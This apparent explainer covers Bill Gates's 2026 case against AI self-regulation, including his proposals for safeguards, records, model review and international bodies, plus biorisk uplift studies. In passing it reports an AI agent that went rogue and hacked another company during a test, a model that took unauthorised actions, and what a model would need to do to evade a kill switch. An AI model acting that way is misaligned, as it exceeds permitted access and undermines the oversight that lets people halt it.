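# Bill Gates's case against AI self-regulation on Meet the Press (September 2026)

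## The interview of 27 September 2026 and the events before it

On 27 September 2026 the American television network NBC aired an interview with Bill Gates on *Meet the Press*, its Sunday politics programme. Gates co-founded Microsoft, was its chief executive for many years, and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works largely on health in poor countries. He told NBC's Kristen Welker that self-regulation by artificial intelligence (AI) companies is not enough, called on Congress to legislate, and warned that people with ill intent could use AI to kill a billion people. Two days later President Donald Trump, who had dismissed such fears as a hoax, praised self-regulation and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies.

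Self-regulation here means that companies set, apply and check their own safety rules, with no legal duty to do so. For example, a company decides which tests a new AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) must pass, runs those tests and judges the results. It may also make a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise, sometimes to a government, that no law enforces. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

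People in this debate worry about two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist asks a model how to make a virus spread faster. Loss of control means an AI system itself causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Against misuse, a company can build safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help (refusals, filters, limits on who gets access). It can also monitor how people use the model and keep records so that someone can find and trace misuse. A kill switch, which halts a running model, is better suited to loss of control. Gates has spoken about both dangers, but his case on NBC rested on misuse.

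### What Gates said on NBC

Gates said, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." According to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026), he wanted politicians and law enforcement to join the discussion of what safeguards and monitoring should look like, and added that this "has to be a required thing." Companies already have their own safeguards, but Gates wanted the law to require them.

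"No one" is an exaggeration, or at least loose wording. Trump and other opponents of new rules say that restrictions would hand China the lead in AI. Someone could believe that and still think self-regulation inadequate, if they thought restrictions would be worse, but Trump praised self-regulation two days later, which suggests that he did not consider it inadequate. The sentence makes more sense as a claim about people inside the industry, whom Gates had been describing for a month as privately worried.

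Gates was lukewarm about the kill switch that some policymakers want federal authorities to have, though he did not oppose it. NBC based the title of its full video on his remark that it is "not enough to have a kill switch". According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, Gates reasoned that AI cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so the switch mostly addresses a future problem. He saw the present problem as a person getting dangerous help from a model that is working exactly as its makers built it. Nobody would think to halt the model unless they knew what the person was doing, and for that, Gates said, "you need insight and records of what's being done".

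Gates said that "AI is certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths", and the number made headlines. TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026) includes a longer version of the quotation, in which Gates concedes that "it's pretty hard to get to 100%" and then says that no weapon has ever been as powerful as "people with ill intent using the latest A.I. tools". The 100% presumably means everybody on earth. If so, Gates was distancing himself somewhat from people who expect AI to wipe out humanity, as he did in October when he told CNN's Jake Tapper (in TMZ's paraphrase) that such fears can get overblown.

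Gates gave no probability or date for the billion deaths. He said that AI is powerful enough for such a catastrophe, not that one is likely, so his statement was weaker than some retellings suggested. A post on X that TMZ reproduced, for example, has him "predicting" the deaths. His claim is still strong because it concerns AI that exists now, so experiments on what people can do with existing models can count for or against it.

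*Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards* (Chen, 2026) quotes Gates's words from the broadcast in its title and also reports his view that bad actors with access to AI tools are the more present danger. *Bill Gates says AI could cause 'a billion deaths'* (Knox, 2026) reports that he attacked the "full speed ahead" approach and urged developers to take more time to consider how they build the technology. Gates rejected the charge that all this is a hoax, saying, "It's not a hoax at all." He also responded to the worry about China by arguing that safeguards would not slow the industry dramatically.

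Gates also said he wanted to talk to Trump in person. Reuters quoted him as hoping that a warning from someone who had spent his life working in the field "will add to what he's hearing from other people". Gates had dined with Trump at the White House in September 2025, but when a reporter from the Seattle technology news site GeekWire asked him in August 2026 whether he had taken his proposals to the administration, he answered that perhaps the reporter could tell him whom to speak to there. In October he was still hoping for the meeting.

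### Where the word "insane" comes from

Gates used "insane", the strongest word linked to his campaign, in an August interview with the news site Semafor about the essay on AI he published that month. Mediaite's *‘This is Insane!’ Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning* reports that he was in a "state of shock" at being more or less the first to say "This is crazy. This is insane." He added, "I'm just deafened by the silence." He was describing the general situation, in which AI was advancing rapidly and hardly any prominent people were raising the alarm, and did not single out self-regulation.

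Gates's remark about self-regulation was a different one, which he made in a New York Times interview published the same day as the essay. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!" The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the interview, as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). A version in which Gates calls self-regulation insane most likely combines these two August remarks. He did not call it insane in his October CNN interview either. TMZ's account of that interview says he thinks it is "a terrible idea" to trust the companies to police themselves, but that is TMZ's wording. It quotes Gates as calling AI "the most dangerous technology humans ever invented", and he argued that society already regulates cars, planes and medicines, which are less dangerous.

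### From June to September 2026

Gates was criticising a specific policy well before the NBC broadcast. In June Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to give the government their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order expressly bars the programme from becoming a mandatory licence or clearance, and the White House finished the framework in early August. Gates told GeekWire that he did not understand it. "What is the threshold that's being examined," he asked, and what does anyone do once a model has crossed it? "The whole thing seems so empty to me." This objection is more precise than anything in the television quotes. If a test has no pass mark and failing it has no consequence, the company still decides whether to release the model.

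In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself) had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company. Reuters attributes the sudden rise in support for federal intervention to that disclosure.

On 26 August Gates published a essay of nearly 6,000 words, the first of several he plans. It covers much more than the NBC interview. Gates's concerns, as listed by GeekWire, include vanishing categories of jobs, fraud and deepfakes, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, engineered diseases, governments that kill without a human taking part in the decision, and AI's effect on how children grow up. Gates wrote that AI could become "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or "the worst source of injustice", and that he saw no current plan for the transition. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* reported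 his view that humanity can no longer wait for a global answer to AI's risks. He proposed new public institutions, a tax on AI use and reserving a class of jobs for people.

Gates was blunter in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) than in the essay. He said that "on the current course and speed" there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", and that neither American party was very knowledgeable or thoughtful about it.

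Gates granted that he might be a flawed messenger. He is immensely rich, and a federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. The release of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's emails in early 2026 had also brought new attention to Gates's dealings with him. A House committee questioned Gates about those dealings for nearly six hours in June, though GeekWire notes that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. In his defence, Gates pointed out that he knows the industry from inside and no longer runs a company for profit. He left Microsoft's board in 2020. His background affects how much weight his word carries by itself, particularly when he reports what other people have told him in private, but it doesn't settle whether he is right.

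In August, Gates based much of his case on private conversations, which readers cannot check. He told The New York Times that technology executives were "very worried" but warned one another not to say so while they were trying to raise "the next trillion dollars". He told GeekWire that everyone he knew at the head of an AI company was worried, "everybody but Elon", meaning Elon Musk of xAI. Within weeks, though, much of the worry had become public.

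The public warnings in September began with researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Osmonbekov quotes him. Self-improving superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than any human and builds its own better successors. According to Reuters's summary, Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

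As Reuters reported their statements, Coxon gave a near date and said what could happen by then, while Hubinger gave a probability over a longer period. Both statements are expert judgements, and a figure like 10% is not based on measurement. They also concern a different danger from the one Gates stressed on NBC. Coxon's accusation is about machines that outgrow human control, whereas Gates was talking about people who want to kill and now have better tools.

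Company leaders followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for pacing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune on 15 September that "capabilities, alignment, monitoring, and safety have to progress together". By the time of the NBC broadcast, Reuters counted the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among those who had called for slower development of increasingly capable systems. The list includes Musk's company, xAI, which Gates had treated as an exception in August. Calling for slower development is different from calling for a law, because a company can slow down without one. Anthropic had briefly halted the training of some unreleased models after one of its systems took unauthorised actions in a British government test, and OpenAI paused training for the second time in under three months. Defenders of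 self-regulation can cite these pauses as evidence that companies stop when something goes wrong, though critics can reply that each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

Trump made his "hoax" remark on 14 September, but accounts differ on what he was calling a hoax. According to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*, it was the claim that AI could seriously harm people, whereas Reuters reported that Trump was dismissing the calls for new laws. Gates answered the first version on *CBS Mornings* on 21 September, six days before the NBC broadcast. He was rather gentle, saying that Trump was where everybody else starts out, asking "Isn't this just like the technologies of the past?" Most of society, Gates said, did not yet realise how quickly AI was moving. Gates was treating Trump's view as a stage that people pass through once they look closely,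 which fits with his wish to persuade the president.

Axios reported that Amodei was to have dinner with Trump at the White House on the Sunday the NBC interview aired. The United States and China had just agreed to start a dialogue on AI, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington.

### How Gates's view changed after 2023

Gates had taken the other side in a similar argument three years earlier, when he disagreed with an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. More than 1,000 technologists and computer scientists, including Musk, signed the letter in March 2023. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that Gates was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands and thought American regulators were failing to keep up, but did not regard AI as a technology one could simply pause.

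Gates set out the fuller argument that July in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) quotes his statement that the future of AI is "not as grim as some people think", nor as rosy as others think. Gates argued that societies can learn from what worked in the past, that AI can help manage many of the problems it causes, and that legislators can adapt old laws and write new ones, as they did when fraud moved online. He thought the best reason for confidence was that "we have done it before".

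Gates had already discussed bioterrorism in that essay. He wrote that "cybercriminals won't stop making new tools", and neither would people who want to use AI to design nuclear weapons and bioterror attacks (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that the effort to stop them therefore had to continue at the same pace, and that a pause would only hold back the defenders. He was "guardedly optimistic" that the security industry would use AI to fight off better-equipped hackers. By 2026 he was citing the same bad actors as a reason for binding rules.

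Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, reported in January 2026 that Gates saw a possible disaster on the scale of the COVID pandemic if AI fell into the wrong hands. By August, according to Tech Brew, he believed that the risk of bioterrorism was about 50 times higher than the risk of a natural pandemic. He had warned in a 2015 TED talk that the world was not ready for a fast-spreading disease, and he later wrote a book on preventing the next pandemic. That background gives him more standing on pandemics than most technology executives have, but the factor of 50 is a personal estimate.

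His view of a slowdown also changed, but less than it may seem. He warns in the August essay that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control", and KION, a Californian station that carried CNN's report, quotes him as saying that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide. He then says that he does not expect one, because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it are too strong. His practical judgement that some people will not stop is much the same as in 2023, though he now regrets that they won't.

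Gates gives several reasons for the change, some stronger than others. One is his own experience. He told The New York Times that technology had stunned him three times. The first was in 1980, when he was introduced to the graphical user interface (the windows and icons that replaced typed commands). The second was in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders visited him at home to show him what would become ChatGPT. The third was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He says coding is the subject he knows best, and he judged the tool "in a meaningful sense better than I am". His account is good evidence of the speed of progress in programming, but much weaker evidence about biology, the subject of his gravest claim, because a pathogen has to be made in a laboratory, while a program can run as soon as it is written.

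Gates also told GeekWire that people in AI had for years named developments that would make them stop and think hard before going on: AI making it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, people becoming emotionally dependent on machines, large numbers of jobs disappearing, and humans losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said, and he saw nobody stopping. He described several of these risks to Axios as "flashing either yellow or red". Of his reasons, this one bears most directly on self-regulation, because if companies crossed thresholds they had set for themselves, their later promises deserve less trust. But "in the process of crossing" is a broad phrase, and the evidence is not the same for every threshold he listed.

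He also explained why the lines failed to hold. He said most people in the industry tell him they might slow down if everybody else did. No company wants to slow down first, because the others would carry on and it would lose ground. Government rules that bind all of them are one way to solve this problem. This part of Gates's case does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. He told The New York Times that companies were simply responding to market incentives, which might conflict with what is best for society.

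Gates credits other people for his views on loss of control, which he used to consider a problem for "many years from now". In August he cited a podcast in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less and less of how their systems work as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could work against their creators. "I mean, what kind of risk have we chosen to run here?" Gates asked. His concern is slightly at odds with his view on NBC a month later that AI cannot yet resist a shutdown. The two views are consistent if he means that people are losing control sooner than he expected but have not lost it yet. That is roughly how he ranks the dangers, with misuse as the imminent one.

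Gates still sees benefits in AI. He still asks it questions at three in the morning, says that on productivity "we are in heaven", and expects it to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce. On the day he answered Trump on CBS, the network also carried his announcement of a new coalition for global access to AI.

Gates was much less calm than in 2023 when he spoke with the columnist and podcast host Ezra Klein, in a conversation The New York Times published on 29 September. Osmonbekov quotes him as saying that AI had crossed a threshold in "its ability to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions", and that this ability "exists today". He said AI could help a small group design a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which once took the resources of a state. Two days earlier he had mentioned a billion deaths. He now gave a lower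 figure, but specified the weapon and the kind of person who would use it. "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing," he added. Governments had built up their own technical expertise in nuclear weapons over the years, but AI came out of private companies, and Gates thinks governments lack the knowledge to deal with it.

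## What Gates wants governments to require

Gates's demands are spread across the August essay and interviews he gave between August and December. Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* in mid-October that Gates had not yet decided exactly what form his campaign would take. The essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), which he published on his own website, has three main proposals: new institutions, jobs that only humans may do, and taxes on AI and robots. His more specific ideas about safety come from the interviews.

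One of Gates's reasons for turning to governments would hold even if every AI company behaved well. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the August text, he welcomes the solutions some companies have proposed but argues that companies should not lead, because some of the questions are outside their expertise and, in a democracy, are not theirs to decide.

Gates also makes two economic proposals about work. According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he wants societies to reserve some work for humans, such as telling a patient that a disease is incurable, because he expects AI to outdo people at so many tasks that retraining will not be enough. He told GeekWire that he had discussed with Claude how to raise the reserved share of work to 40% through shorter workdays and earlier retirement. He admits he doesn't know who should choose the reserved jobs.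 He would also tax robots and AI tokens (the small units in which companies measure AI use), because an employer now pays payroll tax on a worker but can deduct the price of a robot.

### A legal duty to have safeguards

The legal duty Gates called for on NBC was broad, and would presumably begin when a company releases a model and last as long as people use it. He left it to politicians and law enforcement to discuss which safeguards a model must have, how well they must work, and what happens to a company whose safeguards fail.

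Legislators could write such a duty as a list of measures. For example, a model would have to refuse to help make a virus more contagious, and a company would have to check the identity of anyone using its advanced biology tools. Officials can easily check a list, but it goes out of date, and a company could comply with every item and still sell a dangerous model. The law could instead require a result, such as skilled testers failing to get dangerous instructions out of the model after a week of trying. That rule would stay current longer, but somebody would have to run the tests and choose the pass mark. Gates complained that the White House testing scheme lacks a threshold, which suggests that he would want a rule with a pass mark.

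Gates also points out a limit of safeguards. He writes that a model that finds a software flaw so that a company can fix it can also help a criminal exploit it, and that nobody has managed to separate the dangerous abilities from harmless use. If he is right, a filter that judges one request at a time will either turn away security engineers or help some criminals. A company can do better if it knows who the user is or what they have asked over several weeks, which is a good reason to pair safeguards with monitoring, as Gates does.

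When Ezra Klein asked Gates whether AI needed any regulation beyond "normal corporate reputational management", Gates mocked the idea of relying on lawsuits alone: "Say you kill 100 million people. You want to use a lawsuit?" Olson quotes the exchange as an example of the old, sharp-tongued Gates, but his argument is sound. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful because the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. No company could pay for 100 million deaths, and once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, an even bigger one costs its owners nothing more. Lawsuits may still work well against smaller harms such as fraud, but for the catastrophes Gates has in mind, the rules have to apply before anyone is hurt.

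### Review of models that can design molecules

Gates was most specific about AI models that can design new molecules, which he thinks would let someone engineer a new disease. In the New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, he said he would happily debate anyone who argued against mandatory reviews of such systems. He told GeekWire that monitoring should be mandatory for both free and commercial models, and that the rules should prevent a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He called this "kind of like common sense" and complained that he saw no specific proposal to do it.

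In a review, examiners test a model, judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon, and report to whoever decides if the company may release it. Monitoring takes place after release, while people use the model. A review can keep a dangerous ability from reaching anyone, but examiners find only the abilities they test for. Users sometimes discover others, for example by connecting the model to a specialised biology program. Monitoring can detect these abilities, but only after someone has started to use them.

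According to TechSpot, the review would take place before a company releases or widely deploys a model, but Gates gave no timing in the New York Times interview. A review before release makes sense if the worry is that a member of the public will misuse the model. It would be too late to prevent harm during a company's own testing, as when OpenAI's agent broke into another company during a security test in July, or to stop a thief or disloyal employee from copying an unreleased model. Governments worried about those cases would also need to examine models during training.

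"Able to design new molecules" is a poor threshold. Drug researchers use AI to do this, and a general chatbot can also suggest chemical structures, even if most are useless. Read literally, the rule would cover a large part of pharmaceutical research. Yet it might miss a model that explains how to grow and spread a known pathogen, because that requires no new molecule. A better threshold would probably be based on uplift, meaning how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than with other resources such as web search. Experimenters can measure uplift at least roughly, and the rule could exempt a drug-design tool that gives no uplift to a would-be attacker.

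Gates told The New York Times that international agreements should set clear criteria for monitoring and restricting extreme risks like bioterrorism. He has not said what those criteria should be, so his questions about the White House scheme also apply to his own proposal. Gates's review would be compulsory, but Trump's June order rules out making the existing tests compulsory, so his proposal would need a new order and probably an act of Congress.

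### Why a kill switch is not enough

Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) quotes Gates calling the kill switch "kind of a weird thing" on NBC. He argued there that nobody would know to halt a misused model without seeing what its users do. If he is right, a kill switch depends on monitoring, at least when the danger is misuse.

In a hypothetical case, the government has a working kill switch for any AI model, but companies keep no lasting records and nobody reviews models before release. In January, a laboratory technician who wants to make a virus more contagious starts asking an ordinary subscription chatbot dozens of questions, each of which looks like homework or a routine laboratory problem. The chatbot answers, and by April the technician has enough notes and cancels the subscription. In September, hospitals start to see an illness they don't recognise.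 Investigators may suspect that the culprit used AI, but they can't tell which model. Halting every model would take a useful tool away from doctors and vaccine researchers, and the technician would still have the notes.

Now suppose the law requires review and records. Examiners find before release that the model gives practical help with this sort of work, and the company has to limit that help to laboratories it has verified. In January the model refuses the technician's questions but answers a few after the technician rewords them. The company's software flags the account because so many refusals concern one subject. An employee reads the questions together and sees a plan that no single question revealed. The company closes the account and calls the police, who get a court order for the records and visit the technician before there is any virus to release. Even if this came too late,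 the records could still help investigators find the person responsible.

Closing the account is also a kill switch, but it stops only one user. The records make it possible to identify which account to close.

This system could also fail. The examiners might miss the ability, or the employee might mistake the technician for a student. A careful attacker might divide the questions among four companies so that each saw only a quarter of the plan, and Gates has not said whether companies should compare what they see. But with review and records, the authorities have several chances to act before an outbreak, rather than none with the switch alone.

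Gates had another reason for putting the switch second. According to Osmonbekov, he thinks AI cannot yet seize computers and resist a shutdown. He is probably right if "seize" means taking computers over and keeping them, but not if it means getting into them, since OpenAI's agent broke into another company's computers in July. To defeat a kill switch, a model would also have to copy itself onto machines its developer doesn't control, keep running there, and stop people from finding it or cutting the power. Reuters described the July incident as an agent subverting human control, but it reported only a break-in and did not say the agent had survived an attempt to turn it off. Anthropic and OpenAI were also able to halt training when they chose to in the following months, though this is weak evidence because pausing a training run doesn't test whether a running agent would resist.

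Gates's case for records doesn't depend on this premise, because the authorities would need records to catch the technician even if a model could resist shutdown tomorrow. The premise supports only his view that kill switches can wait. If it is wrong, governments should build and test them sooner, in addition to the other measures.

In December Gates gave a different and in some ways better argument. Bragg (2026), in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*, reports that he told an Axios conference in San Francisco that the "off switch" is a misconception. He said the world is coming to rely on AI to watch for cyberattacks and protect power grids and financial systems, so switching it off could cut the power to hospitals or disable the country's cyber defences. People could not safely turn off such an AI even if it did not resist. The argument also applies to loss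 of control, the danger a kill switch is meant to address. It is less convincing for a chatbot, or for one company's model when others can take over its work. Hospitals already keep generators for when the grid fails, and engineers could plan for an AI shutdown in a similar way by deciding in advance what the switch turns off and what runs instead.

### The cost to privacy

Gates has called for records of what people do with AI and for law enforcement to join the discussion about monitoring. He has not said that the police should be able to read the records whenever they like, or how long companies should keep them. His statements are compatible with several arrangements. Companies could hold the records and hand over one person's file when a court orders it, as telephone companies do. They could also be required to report suspicious users, as banks in the United States report suspicious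 payments. Or a government agency could inspect the records directly. These arrangements differ greatly in how much the state would learn about people who have done nothing wrong.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. A large store of these conversations would attract hackers and governments that want to know what their critics think. Gates warns in the essay that AI will make it easier and cheaper to monitor and manipulate public opinion. Compulsory records without strict limits on access would make this easier still.

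The problem is worse because would-be mass murderers are so rare. If a chatbot had 100 million users, ten of whom were planning an attack, company software that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the others would be very good. It would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous. Somebody would have to read the conversations of thousands of biology students, novelists and vaccine researchers to find the nine. These numbers are made up, but any search for very rare people has the same difficulty.

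The proposal Gates made to GeekWire is easier to defend here than general monitoring of chatbots. If only 100,000 verified people could use the functions that design molecules, the same software would wrongly flag about ten of them, and the company would already know who they were and where they worked. This works only if companies can shut those functions off for everybody else. A sensible law would first restrict access to the dangerous abilities and then closely monitor the few people who have it, so that companies could quickly delete most ordinary conversations.

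### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far applies to a model that runs on its developer's computers. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop its use. The technician in the example would then leave no records with any AI company. People can also retrain a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests.

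Gates seems to have had this in mind when he told GeekWire that monitoring should cover free models and that a company must not be able to strip it out of a copy. A law can forbid that, and companies with a business to lose will mostly obey, but a terrorist won't. Nobody would need to strip the monitoring out anyway, because it isn't part of the weights and anyone who downloads them gets the model without it. Taken seriously, the proposal therefore means that nobody could publish the weights of a model above the threshold, wherever that lies, though Gates has not spelled this out.

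Two milder rules are possible, but both have weaknesses. Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to monitor the models their customers run, but this would miss attackers who own suitable hardware. Governments could instead require developers to leave dangerous biology out of the training data for models they publish, though someone with the right data and enough skill might train it back in.

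A ban on publishing weights would hurt universities, small companies and hospitals, which use free models because they can adapt them cheaply and needn't send their data to anyone. Poor countries have the same reasons to use free models, and Gates wants AI to reach them. How much a ban would conflict with that goal again depends on the threshold. A model can advise a farmer about seeds without being able to design a toxin, so a ban limited to models that give real help with weapons would leave most free models alone. A ban on every model that can suggest a new molecule would cover many of the useful ones too.

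Review is the only measure Gates has proposed that can still work for downloadable models. It has to happen before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. It also has to happen in every country, since an American review does not cover weights that a developer publishes elsewhere.

### New institutions at home and abroad

In the essay, Gates gives the highest priority to building new national and international institutions. He argues that existing ones each see only part of the problem (Gates, 2026, *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, long extracts in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio). A labour ministry may understand jobs but not safety, and a business regulator may understand market power but not what AI does to children. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States carried out its largest government reorganisation since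 the Second World War solely to improve national security. Gates expects AI to require much more.

The national bodies Gates describes would set priorities across government departments. He wants national leaders to start by regularly bringing together economists, technologists, labour experts, business leaders and workers to work out where existing institutions are failing and what new powers governments may need. This is mostly a process for deciding on powers, and he doesn't say whether a new body could demand a test, block a release or fine a company. His plan for reviewing models would need a narrower agency with biologists and engineers on its staff and the authority to reject a model. Congress could set up such an agency without waiting for the larger reorganisation, and probably should, because a body responsible for everything from taxes to elections would have too many other duties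 to judge quickly and carefully whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Gates wants an international organisation because even a well-organised country would "still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. He would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, but he says the new body will need more than these. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries' nuclear material matches what they have declared. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common safety standards, which each country's own authorities enforce. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed on dates for phasing out chemicals that destroy ozone and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join.

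Gates doesn't say how these would combine for AI. One possibility is that inspectors would visit the data centres where companies train frontier models, national regulators would apply a common review before release, and member countries would refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members. Gates hints at this in the essay when he calls for the countries that host the leading developers, and those that control critical parts of the supply chain, to start meeting now and agree on shared norms before competition makes agreement harder.

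Nuclear inspection is the hardest part to copy. Uranium and plutonium are physical, scarce and difficult to make, while a trained model is a file. Inspectors could count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but they would learn little from this about what the model can do. They would need to observe the training or test the model, and companies and armed forces will want to keep both secret. Aviation is an easier precedent in one way, because no country gains when a rival's airliner crashes, whereas many governments think they gain by leading in AI.

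Engineered diseases may be the exception, because an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. Even governments competing for the best models have a reason to stop small groups from designing pathogens. The agreement on bioterrorism that Gates described to The New York Times is therefore more plausible than a general treaty on AI, and much more plausible than a worldwide slowdown.

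Gates grants that governments move slowly, if at all, that division within and between countries makes agreement harder than ever, and that the United States and China will have to cooperate to some degree. By December, Bragg reports, he was hoping that a string of AI incidents would get the United States to "wake up". He also says the institutions will take years to build, and gives this as the reason to start immediately. But he told Klein in September that AI can already empower a bioterrorist. If so, the international body will arrive too late for the danger he worries about most, and governments will at first have to rely on national reviews and records, despite the gaps that downloadable models leave in them.

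## Biological misuse: what experiments and forecasts show

Gates wants rules quickly because he believes the biological danger is already here. According to Constantin (2026), in *The most dangerous thing*, he told Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity early in 2026. (Constantin adds that he called it "insane" to leave the industry to regulate itself, so he did use that word about self-regulation, though not on NBC.)

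Gates made three claims about biology that are easy to confuse. He said that AI could "drive" events that cause a billion deaths, that it can already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions, and that a small group can now design something worse than smallpox, a task that was once the work of a state. He had raised the idea about small groups at least as early as August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported him saying that it could take only a few people with advanced AI to develop new pathogens.

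The billion-deaths claim is the hardest to test, partly because "drive" could cover anything from answering a student's question to designing the pathogen. Its defenders would have to show that a disease that deadly is possible, that people could make and spread it, and that AI gives them something they couldn't otherwise get. At least part of the claim about the bioterrorist is easier to test, because researchers can give some people a current model and others only a search engine, and compare how far they get. To test the claim about small groups, they would need to compare a few ordinary biologists using AI with the specialists a state would hire. Nobody can safely or ethically test a whole attack, so researchers use harmless substitutes and exercises on paper, which leave out much of what an attacker would have to do.

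### How many people a billion is

A billion deaths would be about one in eight of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. The usual estimate for the influenza pandemic of 1918 is 50 million deaths, or roughly one in 36 of the about 1.8 billion people then alive, though estimates run from about 17 million to 100 million. The same share of today's population would be about 230 million people, or 460 million on the highest estimate.

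The hundreds of millions of deaths Gates described to Klein would be something like the 1918 influenza pandemic in a more crowded world. A natural virus caused a pandemic of that proportion once, so another is hard to dismiss as impossible, though doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics or influenza vaccine. A billion deaths would be about four times worse than 1918 as a share of the world's population. No epidemic on record has killed that many people, although the Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans.

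A disease that infected half of humanity would have to kill about one in four of those infected to cause a billion deaths. Smallpox killed about three in ten, so such a death rate is possible. But the disease would have to infect four billion people even as the public stayed home, governments closed borders, and laboratories worked on a vaccine, which took them less than a year for COVID. A disease that doctors already know how to recognise and prevent seems unlikely to spread that far. The claim therefore depends largely on AI helping someone create a new disease, which is much harder than copying an old one.

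### Active Site's trial with beginners

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 153 participants, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a field of biology. After everyone had four hours of chatbot training, a statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

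The participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Their five tasks ranged from basic measuring to producing a harmless virus, and together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

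Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some of the parts. About 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a difference less likely to be luck. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got as far as 21 of them. From the pooled results, they estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

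The trial was a weak test because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against an enormous effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate steps into one project. It was harder in that they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. A real attacker might take a year and might have a degree in the subject.

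The trial by Hong and colleagues does not refute Gates, because it ended in August 2025 and he says the threshold was crossed in early 2026. It did show that a year before his NBC interview, beginners using the best chatbots without filters usually failed at a simplified version of the work. That should make people cautious about assuming that the next few models changed the result.

### Why written skill may not help at the bench

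Earlier public studies with human participants, such as those by Mouton, Lucas and Guest and by Patwardhan and colleagues (both 2024), mostly tested planning on paper and finding information. A model can look very capable on such tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built. Its questions often include images and may have more than one right answer. Experts averaged 22%. Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's September 2026 system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model.

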